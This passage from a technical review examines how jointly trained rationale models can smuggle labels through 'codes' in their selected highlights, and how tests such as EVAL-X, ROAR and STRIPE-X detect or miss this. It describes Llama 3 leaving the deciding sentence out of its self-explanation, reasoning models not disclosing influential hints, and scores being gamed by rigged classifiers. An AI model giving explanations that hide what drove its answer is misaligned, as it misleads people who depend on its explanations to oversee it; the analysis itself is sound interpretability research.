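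An attempt to measure each selected token's influence on the predictor was also inconclusive, because the method needed too much computation for inputs of this length. Holvoet suspects that the mask carries the label but leaves analyzing the masks to later work. This suspicion is reasonable because the predictor receives the selected tokens in their original positions and could use that information. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Jacovi and Goldberg did for other models, would be an obvious next step.

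The channel may also be less arbitrary than a position code. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", the penalized selector picked "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu", all from the passage. These words hint at what the claim says. A selector could pick words that match the claim when the passage supports it and a jumble of words when it doesn't, and the predictor could learn to tell the two apart. The label would then depend on the selector's comparison of the passage with the claim, which a reader of the highlight cannot check.

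Even the models with small gaps did not always produce useful explanations. For the claim that the film *Wish Upon* did not star Ryan Phillipe, the best unpenalized model with the 10% limit, or its counterpart with the 20% limit, would be expected to select both the denial and the cast list. The thesis's example of an unpenalized rationale contains only "did not star ryan phillipe" and two separator marks, with nothing from the passage that refutes the claim. The thesis reports how well passages alone predict the label, but not how well claims alone do, so some of the accuracy may come from the wording of the claims, for example if claims containing "not" are usually false.

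### How much of a gap comes from unfamiliar input

An independent predictor can fail on a rationale because the rationale contains no evidence, or because the predictor was not trained on such fragments. The second explanation could apply to Holvoet's BERT, which was trained on complete inputs and was then given only a tenth or a fifth of their tokens.

Hsia and colleagues show that a classifier's behaviour on whole texts is a poor guide to its behaviour on fragments, because two predictors can give the same answers on every whole text and still give the same highlight very different scores. They deliberately rigged an existing classifier by adding a detector that recognises whether an input is a whole text, a highlight or the text left over. The combined system gives the classifier's usual answer for whole texts, but for highlights it reports complete confidence in the label that the detector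 associates with them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this improved the sufficiency score by 0.20 on average, although the highlights and the answers on whole texts had not changed.

The score of 0.49 in the FEVER experiment suggests that something similar may have happened there by accident. Nine of the ten penalized runs and several of the others got this score. In the validation set, 49% of the claims are labeled "supported", so a BERT that predicted "supported" for every unfamiliar fragment would score exactly 0.49.

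This hardly matters for the models that hid the claim, because the BERT trained on passages without claims is a better comparison. Even with the whole passage, it reached only 0.53 on the validation set, while the penalized models' own predictors reached 0.82 from a small part of the same passage. At least 0.29 of the 0.33 gap therefore seems to come from the selection, provided that the passage-only BERT had learned most of what the passages reveal. This argument is the strongest evidence in the thesis because it doesn't depend on how the independent predictor handles fragments.

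The independent BERT scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on selections that included at least 90% of the claim, compared with 0.93 on whole inputs, so short fragments did not by themselves make it fail.

The runs in between are harder to interpret. A model that selected 42% of the claim had a gap of 0.21, but no experiment shows how well a predictor could do with 42% of a claim without relying on a code from the selector. The model's own predictor had been trained on claims with tokens missing and the independent BERT had not, so this difference in training could explain part of the gap.

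Two controls would help. The first is to give the independent predictor random fragments of the same length that contain the same share of the claim. If it fails on those too, the test is measuring its unfamiliarity with fragments. The second, which Hsia and colleagues discuss, is to add randomly masked copies of every text to the training data. EVAL-X goes further and trains on masked inputs alone, but Hsia and colleagues show that it can still give top scores to some selections that merely encode the label.

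Masking at random doesn't fully solve the problem for long texts either. Keeping each token with probability one half leaves about 50 tokens of a 100-token text, and would produce a ten-token fragment less than once in a trillion draws. An experimenter could instead choose a random share of tokens to keep for each text, so that short fragments are common in training too. The masks would still be independent of the label, so the evaluator would have no code to learn.

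### A second dataset

Holvoet repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with MultiRC, where the model uses a passage to decide whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The question and answer play the role of the claim. Four penalized models selected no tokens from the question or answer and scored between 0.59 and 0.64 on the test set, while a BERT with the full input scored 0.74. The four models' gaps on the validation set ranged from 0.03 to 0.08.

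These results point in the same direction but are much weaker evidence. The thesis gives no score for a BERT trained on the MultiRC passages alone, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy a model could reach without the question. The gaps are also small enough that unfamiliar input could explain them. Among the five unpenalized models, the largest gap was 0.11 and the others were at most 0.03.

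The evidence for codes in text therefore comes mainly from one dataset and one architecture. Holvoet chose FEVER because it has an indispensable part that a selector can conspicuously leave out. Film reviews have no such part, since evidence of the writer's opinion may appear anywhere, and codes could be much more or less common there. Both networks were also full BERT models, so the selector could do the whole task itself, whereas a weaker selector might have had no label to pass on.

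### Swapping predictors between training runs

A predictor trained with a different selector would make a useful independent check, because it has trained on short rationales but not on this selector's code. Holvoet notes in a thesis that two separately trained pairs may learn different codes, so that each predictor fails on the other selector's rationales. The thesis doesn't test this, and no published experiment appears to have swapped predictors between runs to look for a code.

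The test would need no further training. For example, Holvoet's seven unpenalized models with the 10% limit provide seven original pairs of selector and predictor and 42 swapped pairs. The swapped pairs should do nearly as well as the original ones if all the models rely on the meaning of the words, but only the original pairs should do well if the models rely on private codes.

Swapping could also produce accuracy far below chance, which unfamiliar input can't easily explain. Suppose that one selector picks the first word for "negative" and the last for "positive", while another does the reverse. Each predictor would then mislabel every rationale from the other selector, and accuracy would fall to 0%. Unfamiliar input alone tends to push accuracy towards chance, about 50%. With several runs, arbitrary codes of this kind should give some swapped pairs very high scores and others very low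 ones, even if the average is close to chance.

A good score after a swap would be less conclusive, because two runs can learn the same code. This is a particular risk when all the models start from the same trained BERT, as Holvoet's did. A poor score can occur even without a code, because a predictor trained with a selector that picks 90% of the claim has had little training on rationales that contain 2% of it. The fairest swaps would therefore be between runs whose selectors pick similar amounts of the claim.

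## Codes that independent predictors miss

An independent predictor gives a low score to a comma that stands for "negative", because without the code a comma is almost useless for predicting the label. Codes are harder to detect when the selector picks real evidence but leaves out what made it relevant. In the noisy three-bit example, the switch c determines whether the label follows a or b, and the selector passes on only the bit that the label follows, leaving out c. This selection encodes, but the chosen bit also predicts the label by itself, so an independent predictor gives the selection a fairly good score.

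### Weak and strong detectors

Puli and colleagues define two standards for scores that could reveal encoding. A *weak detector* gives its best possible score only to rationales that do not encode. A *strong detector* ranks every rationale that does not encode above every rationale that does. EVAL-X, the independent predictor trained on random fragments, is a weak detector but not a strong one.

Their proof uses a version of EVAL-X that measures confidence instead of counting correct answers:

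EVAL-X score = average of ln p(y | xᵥ)

As before, xᵥ is the values in the chosen positions, and y is the correct label. The best possible score is the one that the full input would get. In the three-bit example, the scores are:

| What the selector passes on | Calculation | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 | −0.325 | No |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 | −0.441 | Yes |
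| Always a | 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 | −0.611 | No |
| Always c | ln 0.5 | −0.693 | No |

In the second row, the label matches the visible bit 90% of the time, but EVAL-X gives the match a probability of only 0.7 because it does not account for the selector's choice of that bit. The encoding selection therefore does not get the best score, as weak detection requires, but it still scores higher than two selections that do not encode, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector.

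Weak detection holds because a selection gets the best score only if the visible values always predict the label as well as the full input does. The full input determines what the selector picks, so knowing the choice can't improve that prediction.

This guarantee is of little use when a length limit rules out the best score. Reaching −0.325 takes two bits. If the selector can pass on only one, the encoding selection has the highest EVAL-X score available, and a researcher who compares selectors by that score will prefer it. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of the EVAL-X type, and it mostly learned this kind of selection when limited to one input. Ellinson and colleagues set no limit and found that REAL-X always included the switch. Text highlights usually have a limit, and a tenth of a film review will seldom predict the label quite as well as the whole review.

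### What accuracy leaves out

EVAL-X is an even weaker test if researchers use its accuracy, as most published experiments do. The evaluator gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7 when it receives a = 1 alone, and 0.9 when it receives a = 1 and c = 1. It predicts 1 either way, so both selections reach 90% accuracy. The area under the ROC curve is also the same, because it depends only on how the probabilities rank the examples.

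Puli and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that added two bits of pure noise to the example. Several encoding selections matched the best possible accuracy and area under the curve, so neither measure is even a weak detector. This helps explain why EVAL-X accuracy barely fell in the 2021 experiments on artificial data, even though the selectors often left out the control-flow input.

### ROAR and FRESH

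ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the selected inputs from every example and trains a new model on the rest. The worse the new model predicts, the better the selection's score. In the three-bit example, the remaining inputs carry no information about the label, so the encoding selection gets the best possible score. ROAR is therefore not even a weak detector.

Puli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about FRESH, but the proof in the first version of their paper, from November 2024, treats FRESH as another test of the unselected input. Jain and colleagues describe the opposite, a new predictor trained only on the selected text. The published abstract of Puli and colleagues still lists FRESH among the scores that fail to rank selections correctly.

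In this example, the encoding selection gets the best possible score under either description. A FRESH predictor would receive a single bit with the gaps closed, learn to repeat it, and be right 90% of the time. Its average log-likelihood would be −0.325, the same as with all three bits.

### A penalty for encoding

To build a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure encoding directly and subtract it from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the mutual information between the selector's choice, Eᵥ, and the label once the chosen values are known:

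φ = average of I(Eᵥ; y | xᵥ)

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − αφ

The weight α sets how much encoding costs. The penalty is zero if the selection does not encode and positive if it does.

For the three-bit selection, suppose again that a = 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.7 overall, 0.9 if the selector chose a and 0.5 if it chose b, and the two choices are equally likely. With H again standing for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, but now in natural logarithms, the penalty is:

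φ = H(0.7) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.5)] = 0.6109 − ½(0.3251 + 0.6931) ≈ 0.102

The other possible values give the same result by symmetry. The other three selections in the table have no penalty. Two never vary, and in the third, the visible value of c shows which bit the selector had to choose.

The encoding selection has to score less than −0.693 to rank below all three. The required weight is (0.693 − 0.441) / 0.1017, or about 2.5. Puli and colleagues use a weight of 20 in all their experiments, which lowers the score to about −2.48.

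An arbitrary code scores much lower. Suppose that half of the beer reviews beginning with "pours" are negative, and the selector picks that word only from the negative ones. EVAL-X scores those rationales at −0.693. The choice reveals the label completely, so the penalty is also 0.693, and STRIPE-X falls to about −14.6.

The natural threshold is −H(y), the score for guessing from label frequencies alone, which is −0.693 when the two labels are equally common. A selection that does not encode never scores below this threshold, because its visible values cannot make a well-calibrated predictor do worse than guessing. A score below the threshold therefore indicates encoding, if the estimates are accurate.

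A score above the threshold doesn't rule out encoding. The theorem guarantees a large enough weight for any given encoding selection, but weaker encoding requires a larger weight. At a weight of 20, a selection with an EVAL-X score of −0.441 would stay above −0.693 if its penalty were less than about 0.013.

### Estimating the penalty

In real data nobody knows these probabilities, so Puli and colleagues train two models to estimate them:

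1. The first is the EVAL-X model, which estimates the label's probabilities from the visible values.
2. The second estimates, from the same values, how likely the selector was to choose those positions. It trains both with the correct label as an additional input and with a blank in the label's place.
3. For each rationale, they draw possible labels from the first model. They then measure how far each label shifts the second model's estimate from the one it gives with the blank. The average shift, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty.

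In the three-bit example, the selector chooses a with probability 0.50 when a = 1. This probability rises to 0.64 if the label is 1 and falls to 0.17 if the label is 0. The average divergence is again 0.102.

Another method uses a generative model to write new inputs that contain the visible values and have a given label, then runs the selector on them. For the beer code, it would write positive and negative reviews beginning with "pours" and count how often the selector picked that word. This avoids training a separate model for each selector, but the generated inputs must be realistic.

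Both estimates can be wrong. Puli and colleagues construct a case with two informative bits and two inputs of pure noise, where the label is 1 if the two bits differ. A badly trained EVAL-X model always predicts 1 when given only the first noise input and 0 when given only the second. A selector that picks the first noise input when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. The penalty would still detect this code if the second model were accurate, because the label reveals which input the selector chose.

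A large weight also magnifies small errors in the estimated penalty. The honest selection "always a" scores −0.611, so at a weight of 20, overestimating its penalty by 0.0041 would push its score below the threshold.

Long texts are a harder case because the second model has to learn when the selector would choose one exact set of positions, and a selector that picks 73 words from a 728-word review will rarely pick the same positions twice. The experiments so far avoid this problem by using only a few possible selections.

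### Cats, dogs and coloured patches

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches, with colours on the left and animals on the right. If the colour is blue, the label is the top animal, cat or dog. If it is red, the label is the bottom animal. The colour is therefore a control-flow input. The researchers trained the networks on 8,000 images and scored five selections on 10,000 others. Higher scores are better:

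| What the selector passes on | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that decides the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
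| The animal that decides the label, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding selections the same score as the best honest one. EVAL-X ranks the best honest selection first but ranks the same two encoding selections above "always the bottom animal". Only STRIPE-X scores both honest selections above the threshold of −0.69 and all three encoding selections below it.

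The separation is less secure than it looks in the table. The colour and the relevant animal fully determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would score 0 in the first row instead of −0.34. The penalty estimates also look too low. In the last row, STRIPE-X is 0.46 below EVAL-X, which at a weight of 20 implies a penalty of 0.023. If cats and dogs are equally common, the true value is about 0.216, nearly ten times the estimate. With a weight of 10, this selection would have scored about −0.64 and passed.

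The weight of 20 thus compensated for a poor estimate. Puli and colleagues report that this weight separated the selections whose status they already knew, but someone testing an unfamiliar selector could not check the weight this way.

### The Llama 3 test

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to the words that Llama 3 selected from short film reviews. The final sentence of each review determined which adjective applied to the film, but Llama 3 usually left that sentence out of its selection. One review began, "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when it ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives".

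The researchers generated 10,000 reviews and kept the 8,136 for which Llama 3 made one of its five most common selections. They used fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, for both estimates. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the penalty was 0.114:

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

This is far below the threshold of −0.69, and any weight above about 1.7 would have led to the same conclusion.

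The prompt may have contributed to the omission. Llama 3 was instructed to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. Leaving out the final sentence kept the selection short but broke the first instruction. But the worked examples in the prompt explained the answer by referring to that sentence, which made its importance fairly clear. Testing the prompt without the brevity instruction would show how much of the encoding came from that instruction.

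This 2024 result covers one model on artificial reviews, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. More recent research on how models explain themselves mostly uses other tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Such an edit could reveal a control-flow input, for instance by deleting "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". But replacing the adjective could also change the decision, so an edit can succeed without revealing that input. One prompting method made the edits smaller and closer to human explanations but less faithful.

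Other work suggests that omissions remain a problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers. A tight length limit can make an omission unavoidable. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) restricts explanations to one word. For Puli and colleagues' reviews, a one-word explanation could not include both the adjective and the instruction that made it relevant.

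Researchers also disagree about whether the existing tests apply at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current measures of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the models are so sensitive to small changes in the input. Puli and colleagues limit their definitions to selected inputs and leave free-text explanations to later work.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

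A score can also stop being useful once people optimise for it. This is Goodhart's law, after which Hsia and colleagues named their paper. Their rigged classifier, which recognises highlights and leftover text, increased comprehensiveness even more than sufficiency. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best score of any method before the rigging was 0.38.

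The increase was large because the original classifier was still 77.7% confident in its answer after losing the highlighted words, while the rigged one was only 1.6% confident. The rigging worked because both scores use the confidence of the model under test. An independent evaluator prevents this trick because the model's developer does not control the evaluator's output.

Hsia and colleagues then showed how to get good scores from EVAL-X too. Their first method is the one that highlights the words most typical of the predicted label. They counted a selection as detected if EVAL-X scored more than 10% below the classifier, which was 92.5% accurate:

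| Words highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Highlights of ten or more words passed, even though the method used no information from the classifier except its answer. Many of these words are probably real evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so an evaluator that has never seen the selector can use them.

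The second method tries the words of a review on the evaluator, EVAL-X, until one produces the desired label, then highlights that word. This single word is enough for EVAL-X to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. When the method had no access to EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and selected words by combining their votes. EVAL-X accuracy was then 83.0% with 50 highlighted words and 91.0% with 100.

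These results are consistent with the proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector. The proof assumes exact probabilities and scores their logarithms, whereas Hsia and colleagues used a trained evaluator and measured its accuracy and area under the curve. In theory, STRIPE-X would also penalise many highlights built from the predicted label, because the rest of the review determines which words the method picks.

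It is unknown whether STRIPE-X would remain reliable if selectors were trained to maximise it, as Puli and colleagues suggest. Such training would reward a selector for finding errors in either of STRIPE-X's two models. For example, a selector might learn to use a code that the second model fails to recognise, and it would then receive a high score with no penalty.

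## How joint training arrives at a code and what prevents it

Nobody has to intend a code for one to appear. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, describe a model of Lei and colleagues' type that correctly labelled a beer review as negative about the aroma. The reviewer had complained that "stale cereal grains dominate", but the model's entire rationale was a single hyphen. They trace such codes to a coincidence:

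1. Early in training, the selector picks tokens almost at random and happens to pick hyphens more often from negative reviews than from positive ones.
2. The predictor learns that a hyphen in the rationale means "negative".
3. The selector now gets a lower loss for picking a hyphen from a negative review, so it does this more often and the link grows stronger.

Suppose that the selector has passed on only a hyphen from 12 negative reviews and 6 positive ones. A predictor that fits these 18 cases gives "negative" a probability of 2/3 when it receives a hyphen. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, a hyphen from a negative review gives a loss of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for an uninformative token. A hyphen from a positive review gives a loss of 1.10. Training therefore pushes the selector to pick hyphens in negative reviews and avoid them in positive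 ones. If the next round contains 18 hyphens from negative reviews and 3 from positive ones, the probability rises to 6/7 and the two hyphen losses become 0.15 and 1.95, which strengthens the push.

The selector never receives the label as an input, but the loss depends on the label. To keep lowering the loss, the selector has to learn to recognise negative reviews from the full text, so it becomes a classifier that signals its prediction by selecting a hyphen. Genuine evidence starts at a disadvantage because a phrase like "stale cereal grains" may occur in only one training review in thousands, which gives the predictor few chances to learn from it, whereas hyphens are common.

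The predictor also tends to learn faster than the selector. A review of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible masks, and the selector has to find good ones among them, while the predictor only has to fit the ones it receives. *FR* varied the learning rates, which set how far each training step moves a network's parameters, and the rationales agreed best with people's markings when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. This fits the paper's explanation, because a slow predictor leaves the selector time to find real evidence before the hyphen acquires a meaning. But agreement with people is only indirect evidence about codes.

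Researchers tested whether joint training can undo an existing code. They first trained a selector on its own to pick the first token of a beer review for one class and leave it out for the other. They stopped this training at several levels of accuracy, then trained the selector jointly with a new predictor. They scored the selected tokens by F1, which combines the share of selected tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that the selector found. The standard model's F1 was 65.5 without a planted code. It fell to 43.9 when the planted code was right for 63% of reviews, and to 8.8 when it was right for 76%. In the last case the model still labelled 87.6% of the test reviews correctly, so its accuracy gave little sign of the problem. The experiment shows that a code can survive joint training, but it does not show how often one arises without being planted.

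### Giving the selector a predicted label

A code is easier to learn if the selector doesn't have to work out the label. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives that prediction along with the text. The researchers added the classifier because the standard model lost accuracy when the predictor received only a tenth of the words, and they thought the selector would choose better if it knew which label it had to justify.

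The easiest way for such a selector to lower the loss is to translate the label into a token, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". It doesn't need to learn anything about beer. The researchers expected this problem and tested the label-aware selector both with and without a complement predictor, the third network that tries to predict the label from the leftover text. These are the results for beer appearance with a tenth of the words selected:

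| Model | Labels correct (%) | Selected words that people had marked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 |
| Standard selector | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Standard selector with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Label-aware selector with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 |

The label-aware model performs almost as well as a classifier that reads the whole review, which scores 87.6%. Yet nearly a third of the words it selects come from sentences that aren't about appearance. A partial code would produce both results.

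The leftover text gives stronger evidence of a code. The researchers cut reviews down to the sentences about appearance and trained a separate network on the words that each selector had left behind. The network got 83.1% of the labels right when random words were removed and 85.8% when the label-aware selector's words were removed. The selector had therefore taken away less evidence about the label than random picking would have, but its own predictor was right 87.0% of the time, which is hard to explain without a code.

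Codes may also appear when the selector has no label to start from. In another experiment in the same paper, the standard model mostly picked colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color". The researchers suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one, since most of the reviews begin with the beer's colour. The model labelled 76.4% of the development reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a classifier with the full text. I am less sure than they are that this was a code, partly because drinkers do have opinions about a beer's colour.

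### A correlation that the data do not contain

In 2025, Liu and colleagues gave the origin of codes a statistical form. Take the full stop and the comma, and suppose that every review contains both. Neither mark says anything about the label, so the probability of a positive review given a full stop is 50%. Now suppose that the selector passes on a full stop from 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. If the two classes are equally common, 80% of the rationales that consist of a full stop come from positive reviews. In symbols, with t for the token and g for the selector that picked it:

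P(y | t) = P(y), but P(y | t, g) ≠ P(y)

The mutual information between the mark and the label has risen from 0 to 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits, although no review has changed. The selector's choice depends on the rest of the review, which depends on the label, so the choice carries information about the label. Puli and colleagues use the same dependence to define encoding.

Liu and colleagues attribute the code to an approximation that earlier researchers had overlooked. Joint training maximises the information that rationales carry about labels, measured on rationale-label pairs that have passed through the selector. Earlier work treated these pairs as if they came directly from the data. As a result, training rewards information that the selector added as much as information that was already in the text.

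A correlation that the selector creates differs from an ordinary bias in the data because cleaning the data can't remove it. In the raw beer reviews, a drinker who likes the smell usually likes the look as well, so praise of the smell helps to predict the rating for appearance. Any classifier can learn this shortcut, and researchers can remove it by choosing reviews in which the ratings diverge. Lei and colleagues did so. Liu and colleagues used the cleaned reviews, and one of their models still selected only a full stop from a positive review, though they admit that they cherry-picked this example.

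### The test with random selections

Their main experiment on the cause used reviews of aroma. They removed accuracy from the selector's training objective, keeping only the terms for length and continuity, so that it would pick a tenth of each text regardless of the label. A predictor trained on these supposedly random selections labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly, close to the result for a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor labelled only about 58% correctly when given the same selections. Liu and colleagues conclude that the selections contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label.

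Overfitting explains this result better than a code does. A code needs a selector that chooses differently for the two classes, and training did not reward this selector for doing so. The new predictor also did much worse on validation reviews. If the selector had picked full stops mainly from positive reviews, it would probably have done the same with new reviews, and the predictor could still have used the signal. Memorised fragments would not help with new reviews. Memorising was feasible because there were only about 30,000 training reviews, and about 14 tokens per selection were enough to make most selections unique.

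The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the selections contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random tenth of the words reached 65.7%, still far below 95%, though that was for appearance rather than aroma.

A simple control would be to shuffle the training labels and train the predictor again. If the predictor still approached 95%, it would have to be memorising, because shuffled labels are unrelated to the texts or the selections.

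The experiment supports the first part of the hyphen example, that a predictor readily fits accidental correlations in whatever input it receives. It doesn't test whether a selector learns to repeat those correlations, because this selector wasn't rewarded for doing so.

### Attacking the predictor to correct it

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that tries to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on praise that occurs only in positive reviews, the attacker finds nothing to pick. For two classes, training alternates between these steps:

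- **Attack.** The attacker adjusts its choices so that the predictor outputs the opposite label.
- **Correction.** The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's selection.

With more than two classes, the attacker aims at a randomly chosen wrong label, and the predictor learns to spread its probability evenly.

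One objection is that a negative review may contain real praise, which the attacker could pick and the predictor would then learn to ignore. Liu and colleagues answer with a calculation. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews from which the selector picks some phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews from which the attacker picks it. The predictor's loss is lowest when it gives "positive" this probability:

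1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If P₁ is at least as large as P₂, the result is never below 0.75, so real praise keeps its meaning.

But the formula doesn't take the tokens' meaning into account. If the selector picks a full stop from every positive review and the attacker picks one from every negative review, the full stop also gets 0.75. The correction therefore discourages the code but doesn't rule it out. A full stop now gives a log loss of 0.29, while a phrase found only in positive reviews can still give a loss of zero, so the selector can lower its loss by switching to such a phrase if it finds one.

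The attack success rate is the share of reviews for which the attacker flips the label. It was very high against standard models but fell to about 50% with the correction, which Liu and colleagues interpret as random guessing by a predictor that ignores the attacker's tokens. If a full-stop code had survived, the attacker would have succeeded almost every time, so the drop suggests the correction worked against codes of this kind.

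Neither rate measures codes exactly. Against an uncorrected model, an attacker can also succeed without a code, by picking praise of the taste from a review that is negative about the aroma. A success rate of 50% also doesn't rule out a hidden switch. In the three-bit example, the selector passes on whichever of two bits decides the label. An attacker can pass on the other bit instead. This flips the answer half the time, when the two bits differ.

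The correction also brought the rationales closer to people's markings. These are the F1 scores with about a tenth of the text selected:

| Reviews | Standard model | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

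With longer selections from the beer reviews, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 7.6 points. All the text results come from a single random seed, which is a weakness given how much Holvoet's models varied between seeds, but the score rose in all 12 settings. On two sets of graphs, where the researchers averaged five seeds, the gains were 3.6 and 1.4 points, no larger than the usual variation between seeds.

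Pretrained language models did worse at selecting. With BERT as both networks, the standard model's F1 scores on the three beer aspects were 20.0, 27.6 and 22.8. A more capable selector may rely less on real evidence, but the BERT experiments also used different penalties, so the comparison is rough. The best BERT models combined the correction with the remedy from *FR* and reached 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3.

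### Training the predictor on random subsets

The other remedies interrupt the feedback at different points. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed together with EVAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way, on random subsets of the input, so the predictor can't learn to treat a hyphen as a code for a label. The selector learns to pick small subsets from which this predictor gets the label right. The researchers report similar results when they finish training the predictor before starting on the selector.

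On handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X, a far smaller drop than for the jointly trained methods. The radiologists also preferred its selections on chest X-rays. On the artificial data with a control-flow input, REAL-X selected that input in every example. It also selected 94% to 98% of the relevant inputs, compared with 80% to 86% for INVASE.

However, up to 10.7% of the inputs it selected had no bearing on the label, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the predictor having to work with random selections.

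Puli and colleagues later found a more serious fault. When they limited REAL-X to a single input in their simulations, it left out the control-flow input in at least 80% of cases. On their images of cats and dogs, where it could select one of four patches, it selected the animal that decided the label and left out the colour in every image. The predictor had learned no code, but it predicts better from the relevant animal than from a colour patch, so the selector does best when it uses the colour to choose the animal and passes on only the animal.

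An independent predictor therefore prevents arbitrary codes but not hidden switches. If a second input were allowed, the selector could include the colour, but with real text nobody knows how many words are needed for the full evidence.

### Tying the predictor to an independent one

Holvoet keeps joint training and adds a penalty whenever the model's own predictor disagrees with an independent one. The independent predictor is a BERT trained on whole inputs, whose parameters stay fixed. Both predictors receive the same rationale, and the penalty is the average squared difference between their raw outputs:

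L = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the output of the model's own predictor for example i, ŷᵢ is the output of the independent predictor, and n is the number of examples. If the selector signals "supported" with a code that only the model's own predictor can decode, the two outputs diverge and the penalty rises.

Holvoet trained five models with this penalty at each length limit on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the model's own predictor and the independent one:

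| Share of input selected | Average gap, untreated | Average gap, with penalty | Gap of most accurate run, untreated | Gap of most accurate run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The penalty helped on average at both lengths. At 10%, however, the most accurate model trained with the penalty had a larger gap than the most accurate one trained without it. Someone who trained several models and kept the most accurate would therefore have done better without the penalty, but would have been relying on lucky seeds.

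The gap is also a lenient measure here, because the penalty directly trains the two predictors to agree. The share of the claim that the selector picks is a better check, since the penalty doesn't include it. This share ranged from 2% to 94% in the untreated models and from 60% to 98% in the treated ones. The treated models no longer produced rationales that hide almost the whole claim, which is good evidence that the remedy did more than narrow the gap.

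The penalty still has two weaknesses. The independent BERT may make arbitrary predictions on short fragments, and the penalty then trains the model's own predictor to match them. The penalty also can't detect a hidden switch if both predictors make the same prediction from the visible words.

### Sharing one encoder

*FR* makes a private code harder to learn by having the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part that turns words into numerical representations. Only a small final layer differs between them. The encoder has to represent whole reviews for the selector, so it can't specialise in hyphens for the predictor. The two networks also learn at the same speed.

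The paper offers a proof that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for all uninformative rationales. One step of the proof relies on equal predictions implying equal selections, but different selections can easily lead to the same prediction. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. In the harshest test with the planted first-token code, the shared encoder reached an F1 score of 51.0, compared with 8.8 for the standard model. On ordinary beer reviews, it raised the score from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate.

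Sharing an encoder evidently leaves some room for improvement. When Liu and colleagues added their attacker to this method in 2025, the F1 score rose again in all 12 settings, by 0.2 to 6.9 points.

### Penalising informative leftovers

A complement predictor works against codes indirectly. It penalises the selector for leaving out real evidence, and once the selector includes that evidence, the selector's own predictor can learn from it. On the appearance-only reviews, adding a complement predictor reduced the accuracy of a network trained on the tokens the label-aware selector left out from 85.8% to 73.6%.

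Two human evaluators also tried to guess the sentiment from the text each model left unselected. They said they had too little to go on in 54.0% of cases for the label-aware model with a complement predictor, and in 43.5% for the standard model without one.

The penalty still misses the selections that pass the comprehensiveness test, such as a code added to a good rationale or the three-bit selection.

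### Classifying before selecting

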